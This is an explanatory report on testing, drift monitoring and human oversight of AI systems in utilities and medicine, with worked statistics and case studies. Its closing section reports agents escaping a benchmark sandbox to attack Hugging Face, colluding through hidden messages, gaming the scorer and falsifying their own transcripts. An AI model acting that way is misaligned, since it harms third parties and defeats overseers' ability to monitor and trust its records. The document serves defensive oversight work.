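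The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If its map of the grid is out of date, the assistant may make the same mistake in 20 recommendations in one afternoon, and these are closer to one trial than to 20. At Yokkaichi, the 35-day trial replaced about 3,360 rounds of manual adjustment. That would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% if the rounds were independent, but each one started from the state the previous one had left the tower in, so the number of independent trials was much smaller.

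The formula also assumes that test conditions resemble those in use, and that somebody notices each failure. Six quiet days in May provide almost no evidence of how a system would perform in an ice storm. If such a storm came once every ten years, a utility would have to wait about 3,000 years to see 299 of them. It has to simulate them instead, and a computer can run thousands of simulations in a short time. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they do not correct errors in the simulator. If the simulator's designers did not account for ice bringing down both a power line and the radio mast that staff use to reach the repair crew, 29,956 successful simulations would not reveal the problem.

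### Testing staff together with the AI

The supervisor's 90% catch rate needs testing as much as the assistant's 1% error rate. The safest place to test it is a training simulator, where real staff run a simulated grid on their normal screens while instructors introduce faults without warning.

One kind of fault is advice that is wrong but plausible. The instructors should take examples from the replay and shadow-mode records, which contain mistakes the assistant has made. For example, it might recommend restoring power to line 12 because the repair crew has closed its work permit, when the permit was for line 21. The instructors record whether the supervisor notices the mistake, how long it takes and how they spotted it. They also count the good recommendations that the supervisor rejects, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every mistake.

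By the sample-size rule, supervisors would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row to support a miss rate below 10%. At the assistant's normal rate of one unsafe recommendation every two days, this would take 58 days in the simulator. Instructors will have to plant errors more often, but this may make supervisors unusually watchful and hide most of their automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. The utility can spread the planted errors over many ordinary training shifts, but should still treat the measured catch rate as optimistic.

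Instructors should also take the AI away in the middle of a task. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Saman Zonouz argues that the aim should be a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or is attacked. For example, the AI might stop after the fourth of eight switching steps. Staff then have to work out which breakers have moved, and finish or reverse the job with the fallback (the conventional automation or manual procedure that replaces the AI). A frozen screen that still shows an old recommendation is a harder test, because staff may not realise the AI has stopped.

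Zonouz's laboratory has shown that false data can fool AI systems. Another session could therefore give the assistant one false sensor reading while the supervisor's display shows the correct value. This would test whether staff compare the two readings.

Some crews should face the same faults without the AI. If they do better, the assistant is making the control room less safe, even if its advice looks good when judged on its own. The utility should compare the crews' results separately for each type of fault, since an assistant that helps with routine switching could still slow people down when it fails.

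### The Utah prescribing pilot

A medical pilot in Utah is an example of a staged release. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. The system analyses the patient's questionnaire answers and photographs of their face, and can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

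For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews each one afterwards, up to the 500th patient. (KSL's account suggests that this stage covers 500 further patients, for a total of 600.) After that, physicians review only samples. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports weekly reviews, while *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) describes a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.

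Lund reports that the first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Testing on this many patients could reveal a common error but probably not a rare one. If each patient counts as one independent trial, 100 patients without a serious error would suggest an error rate below about 3%, and 500 would suggest one below 0.6%. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000, the chance of such a case would be about 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500, and a physician would still have to recognise it. If physicians reviewed 10% of prescriptions, the AI would have issued about 30,000 by the time they had examined 2,995.

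The gates are also easier to pass than they sound. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so even a careless prescriber might treat 500 patients without a serious adverse event. The agreement target allows five disagreements per 100 cases, and because it is a simple percentage, a missed skin cancer counts the same as a preference for a different cream.

Agreement rates also do not show who was wrong when a physician and an AI disagree. Doctronic's AI, tested in an earlier Utah pilot, renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, rising to 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* Early data in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* show that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but because reviewers also disagree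 with each other, the state would have to follow what happened to the patients to find out who was wrong.

A third pilot, Legion's renewal of psychiatric medicines, has stricter thresholds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. A good human doctor might not pass if physicians in the Legion pilot disagree with each other as often as physicians first disagreed with Doctronic's AI.

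Acne is still a sensible place to start, because most mistakes will be mild and physicians can correct them. But a utility should not copy the patient numbers. In the invented control room, the assistant would make 500 recommendations in only ten days. About five would be unsafe, enough to show that the utility should not relax its review. If the assistant improved to one unsafe recommendation in 10,000, it would probably make none in those ten days, but the utility still could not rule out a rate of one in 200.

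## Detecting drift after deployment

A test before deployment shows how the AI system performs in its surroundings at the time. Both the system and its surroundings can drift afterwards. The assistant in the invented control room might pass every stage of testing in spring and give worse advice by autumn, even though nobody at the utility has changed it.

Methods for detecting drift exist, but few organisations seem to use them routinely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, calls best practice "nascent" and lists drift detection among the open challenges. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration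 (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Can staff detect it without knowing the true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | Homes install solar panels, and midday flows on local lines fall below anything in the training data | Yes, by comparing new inputs with old ones |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes (concept shift) | Households buy batteries that charge at night, so the same hour and temperature now go with a different demand | Usually not |
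| The sensors | Deposits build up on a chlorine sensor at a water works, and its readings fall although the water is the same | Often, with a second sensor or a laboratory sample |
| The model or its instructions | A vendor replaces a hosted language model with a cheaper version overnight | Yes, by repeating fixed test prompts |

A change detected by monitoring may have little effect on a model's predictions. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care, and nurses use the predictions to decide how often to follow up each patient. In mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit then recalculated the predictions at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the shift. The test had little weight in the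 model, so the effect was apparently small. The same shift in a more influential input could have changed which patients the nurses saw first.

A model's performance can also fall while its inputs look normal, if the meaning of those inputs has changed. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

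A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same source. Suppose engineers have a power line's average daily load for 60 days in the test period and for the last 60 days. They calculate the difference between the averages for the two periods. A computer then splits all 120 values at random into two groups of 60, calculates the difference between the group averages, and repeats this 10,000 times. If only 1% of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

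This version, called a permutation test, detects a change in the average. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can also detect loads that have become more variable around the same average.

Both tests give too many alarms if engineers apply them carelessly. Testing each of an assistant's 200 inputs daily at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms a day. Readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them contain much less information than the 10,000 independent readings the test is designed for. This is why the example uses daily averages, although even these are not fully independent. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so engineers should also set a minimum size of change for raising an alarm.

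### Tracking errors and calibration

Once outcomes are known, the operator can measure errors directly. The error in a demand forecast is the difference between predicted and actual demand. For a model that gives probabilities, engineers also check calibration. Of the pumps given a 20% chance of failing within 30 days, about 20% should fail. If 40% fail, the model underestimates the risk, but it may still rank the pumps in the right order, in which case rescaling its outputs may be enough. If the pumps that fail no longer score higher than the others, the model needs retraining or replacement.

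A model's success rate can fall because of something outside the model. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm, in use since January 2019, to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated its scores for 2016 to 2021, using records of more than 5 million veterans a year. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% at the start of the period to 14.3% at the end. This amounted to about 18,000 extra false positives.

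A lower base rate, rather than a worse algorithm, would account for nearly all of this decline. The share of all patients who had one of these outcomes fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, which alone would have reduced 18.3% to about 14.5%. The algorithm identified about 48% of the patients who had one of these outcomes at both ends of the period.

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic. Performance and 19 of the inputs, including hospital admissions and telehealth visits, shifted after it began. Rebuilding the algorithm without the inputs most associated with drift did not help, as one would expect if a change in the base rate was the main cause. A utility that retrains its model whenever the share of alarms that are correct falls may likewise waste its effort.

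### A worked example: the cumulative-sum chart

A small but lasting increase in error is hard to see among ordinary daily ups and downs. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart makes it visible by adding up the excess:

*S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)*

Here *z(t)* is the error on day *t*, minus its normal average and divided by its normal standard deviation. The allowance *k* removes ordinary fluctuations, and *S* never falls below zero, so a long good spell cannot hide a later problem. The chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, *h*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift to be detected, so a value of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

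Suppose the assistant in the invented control room also forecasts the load on a line. Its average daily error is normally 20 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 4 (both also invented). On day 3, a fault begins to increase the errors. The utility uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Day | Error (megawatts) | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
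| 4 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 28 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 7 | 25 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 25 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 27 | 1.75 | 5.50 (alarm) |

A simpler chart that flags only values more than three standard deviations from the average would have flagged nothing, because no daily error exceeded 32 megawatts. Such a chart takes about 44 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

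The statistics-software company SAS publishes tables of how long CUSUM charts run before raising an alarm. The figures below are in days, for *k* = 0.5.

| Threshold h | Between false alarms | Between false alarms, with a second chart for decreases | To detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | To detect a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 59 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | 168 | 8.4 | 27 |
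| 5 | 931 | 465 | 10.4 | 38 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 1,277 | 12.4 | 51 |

Descriptions of this chart, including one from JMP, another maker of statistics software, often give 465 days between false alarms for *h* = 5. That figure applies to a pair of charts, one for increases and one for decreases. The formula above describes a single chart, which gives a false alarm only once every 931 days on average. A utility may need only the chart for increases when it monitors errors, but it needs both for a sensor reading.

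With *h* lowered from 5 to 4, the chart detects the one-standard-deviation shift two days sooner but gives nearly three times as many false alarms. The right choice depends on how much harm two days of worse forecasts would do. These figures are averages, so a false alarm can come in the first week. They also hold only if errors are independent from day to day and follow a bell curve. During a heatwave, one bad forecast tends to follow another, so a real chart will give more false alarms than the table shows unless the engineers allow for this.

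### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary statistical test is designed for one look at the data. If engineers repeat a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data each day, the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds 50% after 14 days and 95% after 59. The CUSUM chart avoids this problem by letting engineers set how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one even if the system is stable. Conformal test martingales offer a stricter guarantee by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

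The method resembles betting against the claim that nothing has changed. It works as follows:

1. For each new case, the software calculates how strange it is, for example by the size of the forecast error.
2. It compares this error with earlier ones. The conformal p-value is the share of errors, including the new one, that are at least as large (the software breaks ties at random). If nothing has changed, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
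3. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that p-values will be small. One simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − *p*. A p-value of 0.1 turns $1 into $1.40, while a p-value of 0.9 turns it into $0.60.
4. The software raises an alarm when the money reaches a chosen multiple, *c*, of the starting sum.

If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches $100 is at most 1 in 100, however often staff check. After a harmful change, small p-values become common. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn $1 into $111. In practice, the software splits the money among several bets and leaves some unbet, so that the gambler does not lose everything during a long quiet period.

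The guarantee requires that the order of the cases carries no information, which is rarely true of a power grid, where summer follows spring. An ordinary martingale would therefore raise an alarm when the weather changes, even if the forecasts were as good as ever. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by weighting the reference data. If hot days are three times as common now as in the reference data, each old hot day counts three times as much in the comparison. The software estimates the weights as new data arrive. An alarm then means either that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work.

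A second martingale that uses only the inputs helps tell these explanations apart. If both raise an alarm, extreme inputs are the likely cause. If only the main one does, the relation has probably changed. The main martingale needs true outcomes, so a utility that lacks them cannot use it.

On three public datasets with an artificial change, the weighted method needed on average 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, while a comparable method that directly tracked the rate of prediction failures needed 537 to 803. When both methods had to meet a looser false-alarm standard, similar to that of a CUSUM chart, the advantage shrank, and on one dataset there was practically none. Prinster and colleagues had to correct their main theorem in a later version because the original proof lacked a necessary condition. They report that the correction does not affect the experiments, but a utility would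 be wise to try the new method alongside an older chart.

### When the vendor changes the model

A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers, so the customer cannot see whether it has changed. Three times in 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X received a model with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

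In the basic check, the customer sends a fixed set of prompts, stores the answers, then repeats the prompts on a schedule and compares the results. Since answers vary even when the model stays the same, the customer has to compare the old and new answers statistically. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to samples of generated text and detects both changes of model and subtle changes to the prompt.

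Long answers cost money, so later methods use very short ones. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one, and some providers disclose the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even if the model stays the same, so the researchers average them over several requests and apply a permutation test. In laboratory tests, the method detected very small amounts of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of one OpenAI model, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

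They then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per service per year. The rate ranged from none at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at another provider. No provider confirmed the changes. Of those the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

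In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that detects changes to a model from its answers alone, because only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for language models, disclosed the probabilities. The method looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a tied prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie.

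The software finds prompts on which the model is tied between two answers by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get differing answers. It records 50 answers to each of five tied prompts as a reference, and later requests three new answers to each. If the tie is even, three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of drift. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

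In a 23-day trial on 53 services, the method identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

These methods show that a model has changed, but not whether the new one is better or worse. After every detected change, the utility should also run its own test cases with known answers, such as old switching requests that conflicted with a work permit. If staff can reach the model only through a vendor's product, the contract should require the vendor to run the checks and share the results. Providers can also obstruct testing. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible there. In principle, a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the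 old model to hide the change.

Records should show which version of a model produced each answer. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software used at six hospitals that stores clinicians' feedback with the model version. Staff can then see whether complaints increased after an update.

### Late and misleading outcomes

The Veterans Health Administration has to wait 90 days to learn whether a prediction was right. If it kept a weekly CUSUM chart of errors with the settings above, a shift of one standard deviation would take about 10 weeks to detect, plus the 13-week wait for outcomes. In the meantime, staff can monitor only inputs and predictions, which may look normal even if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. When outcomes are slow, a utility should look for an earlier substitute, such as a worn bearing, which an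 inspection can reveal months before the pump would fail.

A useful warning may also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model warns about 100 transformers, 60 of which would fail if nobody acted. Crews repair 50 of these in time. Only 10 of the 100 then fail, so the failure records make 90 of the warnings look like false alarms, when only 40 were. If engineers retrain the model on those records, it will learn to treat signs of approaching failure as harmless.

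The best remedy is to record what the crew found, so that a warning counts as correct if it led them to a cracked insulator. Engineers can also look separately at warnings nobody acted on in time. Deliberately ignoring a random sample of warnings would give cleaner data, but is acceptable only where a failure would be cheap and harmless.

The people who check an AI can distort the data too. In the invented control room, the AI makes 0.5 unsafe recommendations a day and the supervisor rejects 90% of them, or 0.45 a day. Suppose the unsafe share doubles to 2%, or one a day, while the supervisor's catch rate falls to 45%. The utility would still record 0.45 justified rejections a day, so a chart of them would look stable, but the number of unsafe actions that take effect would have risen from 0.05 to 0.55 a day.

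Independent checks can prevent this. Engineers could examine 10 of the 50 daily recommendations at random, whether or not the supervisor approved them. In a 30-day month they would expect to find three unsafe ones at the old rate and six at the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. After six months they would expect 18 and 36, a much clearer difference, but that is very late. Because counting rare errors is a slow way to detect drift, the utility also needs the faster checks on inputs and model versions.

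### Seasons and too many alarms

If a utility calculates its baseline average from May data, its charts may raise an alarm every winter. To avoid this, the utility can compare January with previous Januaries, adjust for temperature, or use a weighted test. In the first year, when it has no earlier winter with the AI in use, it can run the model on last winter's records to create a reference.

Some monitoring software compares each day only with the day before. This method works well despite seasonal changes and detects a sudden replacement of the model, but it can miss gradual drift. If a sensor's reading falls by 0.1% each day, it hardly differs from the previous day's, but after a year it is about 30% too low. The utility therefore also needs to compare each day with a fixed reference.

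More charts also produce more false alarms. One chart with *h* = 5 gives a false alarm every 931 days, but 200 independent charts would give one about every five days. With *h* = 4, they would give about four a week. CISA warns that alarm errors distract staff and can lead to further mistakes. Most drift alarms can go to an engineer instead of the supervisor. The supervisor should hear immediately only about drift that makes current advice unsafe.

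Engineers can also rank inputs by their influence on the model. Kolla and colleagues compared how far each input had shifted with how strongly it affected the predictions. Engineers can also wait to see whether a change lasts. In the trial on 53 language-model services, the researchers counted a change only if it persisted for at least four days. This filters out brief disturbances, but the invented assistant would make 200 recommendations in four days, so the utility should take precautions sooner.

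### What follows an alarm

The infrastructure operator should decide in advance what action each type of alarm will trigger. CISA's voluntary guidance recommends setting thresholds at which operational technology returns to non-AI systems. *Statement 38*, part of an Australian government standard for public agencies, requires them to monitor drift against predefined metrics and ensure that staff know when and how to intervene.

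In the invented control room, an engineer might respond to a shift in one minor input just by checking the sensor. A rise in errors or an unexpected change of model is more serious, and the utility should reduce the assistant's authority without waiting for a diagnosis, which may take weeks. An AI that operates breakers can go back to giving advice, and one that gives advice can go back to shadow mode while staff use the fallback. A false alarm then means a few days of less convenient work, provided that staff are still practiced in using the fallback.

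Next, engineers look for the cause. They should rule out a faulty sensor before retraining the model, because training on wrong readings will build the errors into the model. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a paper on kidney disease, recommends starting with a simple rescaling of the predictions and moving on to partial or full retraining if necessary. This is sensible outside medicine too, since a smaller change is easier to test.

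The repaired system then has to pass replay and shadow mode again, like any new version. Finally, the person who approved the original system should approve the new one, and engineers should recalculate the normal average for each chart. Otherwise the charts will compare the new model's errors with the old model's average.

### Approving changes in advance

If every small update needs full approval, vendors will have a reason to avoid updates, including useful ones. The FDA deals with this problem in AI medical devices through what it calls a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

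The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the data, tests and required results for each change, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a plan might allow the maker of software that reads heart scans to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, as long as the software still detects a set share of abnormal hearts. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to diagnose another disease, may need a new application.

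A utility could agree on a similar plan with its vendor. The plan might allow monthly retraining on the same kinds of data if the new version makes no more unsafe recommendations than the old one on a hidden set of past cases. It would not cover new tools, new permissions or a different underlying language model. The utility would also have to control when an update takes effect. If the provider of a hosted model can replace it overnight, the new version will be in use before the utility can test it, so the contract should require the provider to keep the old version available until the new one has passed.

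## Detecting loss of human control

An infrastructure operator can lose control of an AI system while every drift chart looks normal. Suppose the assistant in the invented control room gives perfect advice for a month. During that month, the supervisor gets used to approving its advice without reading it, and a technician unplugs the stop button while moving a desk. The error rate stays at zero, but the utility can no longer catch or stop a dangerous recommendation, and it may not find out until the assistant makes one.

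Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency. Control can fail in three ways:

- Supervisors stop checking. They still approve each action but no longer look for mistakes.
- The means of seeing or stopping the system fail. An alarm, a display or a stop command no longer works, and nobody notices.
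- The AI acts outside its authority. It acts without approval, or uses a tool or account that nobody gave it.

The table lists signals the utility could log for each. All the values are invented, and a real utility would set its own after a few months of measurement.

| What may have failed | Signal | Normal value | Alarm threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Median review time | 90 seconds | Under 45 seconds for a week | Engineers re-examine a random sample of approvals |
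| Checking | Override rate (share of recommendations rejected) | 1–2% | Under 0.5% or over 4% in 30 days | The utility plants errors to find the cause |
| Checking | Planted errors caught | 90% | Under 80% of the last 60 | A second person reviews every recommendation |
| Seeing | Test events that reach the supervisor's desk | One a minute | Three missing in a row | Staff switch to the fallback and a separate display |
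| Stopping | Time to stop the AI in a drill | 20 seconds | Over 60 seconds, or any failure | The AI may not act until a repeat drill succeeds |
| Authority | Actions without a recorded approval | 0 | 1 | Staff stop the AI, check the breakers and save the logs |
| Authority | Use of unapproved tools or accounts | 0 | 1 | Staff stop the AI and cancel its passwords and access keys |

Some alarms that the AI has acted without authority will be false. For example, a supervisor might approve a switching action by telephone during a network fault and forget to record it. Staff should still stop the AI before investigating, as with serious drift.

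The signals about checking should go to a shift manager or engineer, since a supervisor who has stopped paying attention is unlikely to notice it. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they look for patterns over days or weeks.

Detecting a loss of human control requires good records. CISA warns that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce. For each recommendation, the utility needs to record at least the data the AI received, the model version, who approved it, how long they took and the command that reached the breaker.

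### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

If the supervisor rejects only one or two of the assistant's 1,500 recommendations in 30 days, the recommendations may have become very good, or the supervisor may have stopped reading them. The table compares these explanations, again with invented figures.

| Explanation | Unsafe share | Share caught | Justified rejections in 30 days | Unsafe actions that take effect |
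|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has improved | 0.1% | 90% | 1.35 | One in 200 days |
| The supervisor has stopped checking | 1% | 9% | 1.35 | One in about 2 days |

The override rate is the same in both control rooms, but the second is about 90 times as dangerous. A high rate is also ambiguous, because the assistant may have got worse or the supervisor may be rejecting good advice, as clinicians in the Kenyan trial often did.

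Review times have a similar weakness. An experienced supervisor may need only 15 seconds to review a routine request. If managers reward long reviews, supervisors can leave the window open while they do something else. A change in either signal is a reason to investigate, but neither measures how many unsafe recommendations supervisors approve.

### Planted errors

To measure that, the utility can plant unsafe recommendations in live work as well as in the training simulator. Airports do something similar in baggage screening, where real bombs are so rare that a screener could miss every one for years without anyone knowing. Their software projects images of guns, knives or explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags. It shows a message that the threat was artificial if the screener stops the bag, and reports a miss if the screener lets it through. Managers can then compare detection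 rates over time.

A planted switching recommendation could open or close a real breaker, whereas a false image in an X-ray picture cannot hurt anyone. The utility therefore needs a separate device between the approval screen and the breakers to recognise and block planted recommendations. Staff should test this device before each series of planted recommendations, and stop planting them during emergencies, when a false recommendation would waste time that the supervisor needs.

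Suppose the utility plants 60 unsafe recommendations over a month, all blocked from execution, and the supervisors catch 42. That is 70%, but a sample of 60 leaves some uncertainty. The Wilson formula gives a confidence interval for a share *p* measured in *n* trials:

*[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 60, the interval is (0.732 ± 0.120) ÷ 1.064, or roughly 57% to 80%. This range excludes the 90% the utility had assumed. If the supervisors really caught 90%, the chance that they would catch 42 or fewer of the 60 would be less than 1 in 50,000.

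At 70%, about one unsafe action takes effect each week, instead of one every 20 days. Even at 80%, the top of the interval, one would take effect every ten days, twice the assumed rate. The utility should add a second reviewer or reduce the number of recommendations, then plant another 60 to see whether the change has helped.

The result is a poor measure of individual performance. If six supervisors each saw ten planted errors, one who caught seven would have a detection rate with an interval of 40% to 89%. Disciplining anyone on that basis would be unfair, and staff who expect punishment will put their effort into spotting the tests.

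As in the simulator, the measured catch rate may be too high, because two planted errors a day, on top of the assistant's own 0.5, mean that supervisors see five times as many unsafe recommendations as usual. But the real catch rate could also be above 70% if the planted errors were harder to spot than the assistant's own.

### The 2003 blackout

Attentive staff can also lose control if their equipment doesn't show them a problem. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. AI played no part, but a joint US–Canadian task force found that alarm software had failed without alerting staff, which helped cause the blackout.

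Software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, was supposed to alert the control room whenever a line disconnected or equipment went outside its limits. When the software stalled, no warning appeared, and staff took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

| Time | What happened | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nothing |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility telephones about a line that briefly disconnected | Staff have no alarm for it and discount the call |
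| 14:41 | The server running the software fails, followed at 14:54 by its backup | IT staff receive an automatic page but do not tell the control room |
| 15:05–15:41 | Three major lines touch trees and disconnect, one after another | No alarm sounds, though more telephone calls come in |
| 15:42 | A member of staff realises that the computers are not updating properly | The alarms have been out for 88 minutes |
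| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects, and failures spread across the region | It is too late to contain them |

The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's staff could have done this, but they did not know in time that they needed to. Besides the alarm failure, the causes included FirstEnergy's failure to keep trees clear of its lines and to understand how vulnerable its part of the grid was.

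The regional grid coordinator, Midwest ISO, should have provided a second check, but its software for analysing the state of the grid was not working for most of that afternoon. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them on again. Two organisations were therefore monitoring the same grid with faulty tools, and neither tool alerted its users to the fault.

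### Heartbeats and independent monitors

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it is working. A separate device monitors the signal and sounds an alarm if it stops, so that operators don't mistake silence for normal operation.

A heartbeat signal from a server can miss a failure in the software running on it. FirstEnergy's server kept running for 27 minutes after its alarm software had stalled, so a heartbeat from the server would have looked normal. A safer method is to send an artificial event, such as a breaker trip marked as a test, through the whole alarm chain every minute and check that it appears on the supervisor's desk. If the event doesn't appear, the warning must go to the same desk. FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted the failed server without checking with the control room that the alarms worked again.

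The utility also has to decide how many missing events should trigger the alarm. Suppose the network loses one event in 1,000. At 1,440 events a day, triggering the alarm after a single miss would cause about 1.4 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. Waiting for two misses in a row would cut this to about one false alarm every two years, and waiting for three would almost eliminate them. These figures assume that losses are independent, but a real network fault often loses several events together, which would make false alarms more frequent. Three is therefore a sensible choice, and staff would still learn of a failure within about three minutes.

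FirstEnergy had a backup server, but it took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes after the first server. A monitor is independent only if it keeps running when a fault stops the main system, which usually requires separate software, power and data. If two monitors each independently miss 5% of failures, both will miss only 0.25%. But if 2% of failures cut a power supply that the monitors share, both will miss at least 2%, eight times as many.

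In the invented control room, a small recorder at each substation could read the position of every breaker directly from its contacts. A computer that the AI cannot reach would compare any change in position with the list of approved actions. It would detect an unapproved change even if the AI's log showed nothing unusual.

The utility also has to test the stop command, because staff who see a problem still need a command that works. In a drill, an instructor picks an ordinary moment, sometimes on a night shift, and asks the supervisor to stop the AI. The drill measures the time until the AI's last command has taken effect. If the screen shows "stopped" after 2 seconds but a command already in the queue moves a spare test breaker after 40 seconds, the time to stop is 40 seconds.

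### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent with access to computers may be able to tamper with the records that people use to monitor it. An extreme case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the models instead broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

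OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

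The agents believed the scorer would read the transcripts of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Some replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while the computer carried out another. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. All of it consisted of small tests, though they could not rule out that they had missed larger cases. The agreed scope of their investigation did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

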